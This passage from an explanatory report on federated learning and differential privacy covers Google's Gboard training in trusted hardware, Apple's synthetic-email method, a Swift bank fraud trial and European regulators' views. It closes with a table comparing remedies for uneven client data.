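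Phones cannot train the larger models that Gboard uses for proofreading, so Google uses private data indirectly. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, describe how phones train a small model with DP, which then scores synthetic text. Google trains the large model on this text, giving more weight to the examples that look most like real typing. By the post-processing property, the scoring adds no privacy loss. But according to *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), the weights also depend on the results of live tests. Those results come from users too, and Google's earlier guarantees excluded such tests.

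Xu and Zhang also report that, by July 2025, DP covered every Gboard language model that Google had trained on user data.

### Moving the training into trusted hardware

Users had no way to check that Google's server added the noise. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, listed this among the main unsolved problems of federated learning. Google first addressed it in a simpler task than model training, finding new words that people type. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how trusted hardware made the server's privacy software open to inspection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) still called model training on such hardware a promising frontier.

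Google has since built that system and uses it for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it works:

1. Before sending anything, the phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its training data and uploads it once.
3. A key service, which itself runs on trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to the listed programs.
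4. The program trains the model with DP and releases only noised versions.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it adds the noise. If the program crashed and repeated a round it had already released, an observer would have two results with different noise and could average some of the noise away. The key service therefore prevents the program from going back past its last release.

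The new system also reaches more phones. During 38 days of ordinary federated training for a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million of the available phones, and it favoured those that were available often or at unpopular times. With trusted hardware, Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it evenly. This removes the link between a phone's data and when it is online, a kind of unevenness that Dirichlet experiments leave out.

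The program can also spread out each phone's contributions. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this cut the most rounds one phone could join from eight to three, and the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 matched the existing model, with ρ = 0.641, on typing speed and corrections. By the formula above, the lower ρ reduces the maximum share of members an attack could find from about 12% to 5%. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

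The raw data leaves the phone, so this is no longer federated learning by the usual definition. Google now defines the term by whether clients control who can use their data and how. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that today's trusted hardware has known security weaknesses. If its protection failed, an attacker could read what people typed, which is worse than seeing their updates. The keys expire after a set period, which limits how long the data is at risk.

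### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple described a method in 2025 that works much like PrE-Text. It produces realistic emails for improving features such as summaries, without collecting users' emails. A language model writes emails on many topics. A small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics then each vote for the one closest to a few recent emails on the device. Apple can then write variations on the most popular ones, for example by replacing tennis with football in an invitation.

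Each device adds the noise itself by sometimes sending a random answer, so only common topics show up. Suppose 100,000 devices choose among 1,000 emails, and each device reports its true choice with probability 5.2% and each other email with probability 0.095%. This gives ε = 4 for one answer. Every email then gets about 95 votes by chance, give or take 10, and an email stands out clearly only if about 770 devices truly chose it. Apple says its related system for custom emoji reveals a phrase only when hundreds of people use it.

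Apple's account includes neither its ε nor any measure of how much the synthetic emails improved its models, so outsiders can't judge the tradeoff between privacy and model quality. The method suits a company that has very many users and wants to learn what they have in common.

### A trial with thirteen banks

Small consortia publish much less about privacy. Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for international payments, tested federated fraud detection with 13 banks. According to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025), the models were twice as effective at spotting fraud as one trained on a single bank's data. This shows the value of joining, but only a comparison with a model trained on pooled data would show how much accuracy the federation gave up.

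The trial used ten million synthetic transactions, so it put no customer's privacy at risk and showed little about how the real differences between banks would affect the model. Swift says it aims to demonstrate an effect on real-world fraud.

According to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*, the planned design combines secure aggregation with encryption of each bank's data. This leaves the sum of the banks' updates and the finished model exposed. Thirteen banks are too few for client-level DP, but record-level DP could be practical because banks of this size handle many transactions.

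In medicine, uneven data can be the reason for sites to train a model together. *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of brain tumours. The tumours vary so much, and laboratories prepare and stain tissue so differently, that no single site had enough data to train a model. Differences in staining are differences in features, and in Li and colleagues' benchmark these harmed FedAvg far less than uneven classes did.

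### What regulators say about updates and shared data

European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, but not anonymous data. If a hospital's updates are personal data, it has to justify sending them much as it would justify sending patient records. In a joint 2025 paper, the EDPS and the Spanish data-protection agency warn against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous. They advise each federation to ask whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the parties exchange. The paper is not an official policy position.

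Assessments of whether training data can be reconstructed from model updates can become outdated quickly. The EDPS paper describes reconstruction as complicated and possible for only a fraction of the training data. A year later, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly whole batches of photographs from single-step gradients. A consortium that sends such gradients and assessed the risk in 2025 would have to reassess it.

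Some of the paper's advice also conflicts. It recommends secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing any one client's model, but it also suggests examining each client's model to stop sabotage. To check data quality, it suggests that the server ask clients for statistics about their data, which could reveal a client's class shares.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave similar advice in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post on the blog of the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The regulator asks organisations to consider an attacker who sees gradients, a single client's update or how the model changes over time. It accepts that DP can make a model's output anonymous if the noise is strong enough, but sets no value for ε and warns against assuming that DP will always succeed.

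These documents focus on updates and models, but the same test applies to the data that clients share to fix unevenness. A hospital's raw scans are plainly personal data. Distilled images would often count as personal data too, since Chen and colleagues identified most of the members behind one distilled set. The EDPS credits federated learning with reducing the personal data that organisations exchange, and a federation that shares examples loses some of that benefit.

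Calling a dataset public doesn't settle the matter either, because European law has no general exemption for personal data that is already online. This supports the objection that Tramèr and colleagues raised to pre-training on web data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued a related opinion in December 2024. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *European Data Protection Board guidance on safeguarding personal data in AI technologies*, the opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous and what follows if its developer broke the law in building it. Both questions are relevant to a federation that starts from a downloaded model.

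### The remedies compared

In the table, "updates" means ordinary updates without noise, which need protection of their own.

| Remedy | What leaves the client | Who sees it | Formal guarantee | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples for every client | Updates | Server | None for the updates | Someone has published similar examples of the missing classes |
| Clients' own examples for every client | Raw records and updates | Server and all clients | None | The people in the records have agreed to share them |
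| Averages of many examples (FedMix) | Averaged images and labels, and updates | Server and all clients | None | Large groups, and class shares that are not sensitive |
| Encoded mixtures (InstaHide) | Scrambled blends of images | Server | None | Nowhere sensitive, since attackers recovered the originals |
| Partial images with noise (FedFed) | An altered copy of every image, its label, and updates | Server and all clients | Too weak to matter at useful noise levels | Very uneven classes and images of low sensitivity |
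| Images of pure noise | Updates | Server | The images reveal nothing, but the updates have no guarantee | Clients that hold at least some examples of most classes |
| Distilled or generated images | Artificial images, and sometimes updates | Server and often all clients | None, unless clients add noise before making them | Many examples per class, and distillation that does not start from private images |
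| Images made from noised totals (FedKT-CSD) | Sums for each class, once | Server, as totals over all clients | Record-level DP, with class labels public | Few or many clients, enough records per class, and a suitable public autoencoder |
| Synthetic text that clients vote on | One noisy choice per round, or a share of a noisy total | Server | Client-level DP | Very many phones, and topics that many users share |
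| Predictions on public images (FedMD, DS-FL) | Scores for thousands of images per round | Server, while clients get the averages | Only if clients train with DP | Clients with different networks, and class shares that are not sensitive |
| Noisy votes on public images (PATE) | One vote per image | Whoever counts the votes | DP for a client's whole dataset, against people who see the student model | Hundreds of clients that can each recognise most classes |
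| Public pre-training | Updates | Server | None for the updates or the public data | Most federations, if the public data resembles the task and the publisher is trustworthy |
| Client-level DP | Clipped updates | Server, or only the total under secure aggregation | Yes, and against the server only if clients add the noise | Thousands of phones per round |
| Record-level DP | Updates from noisy training | Server | Yes, for each record | A few hospitals or banks with many records each |
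| Training in trusted hardware | Encrypted raw data | Only the approved program, if the hardware is secure | Client-level DP that outsiders can check | Large numbers of phones, and users who accept that their data leaves the device |
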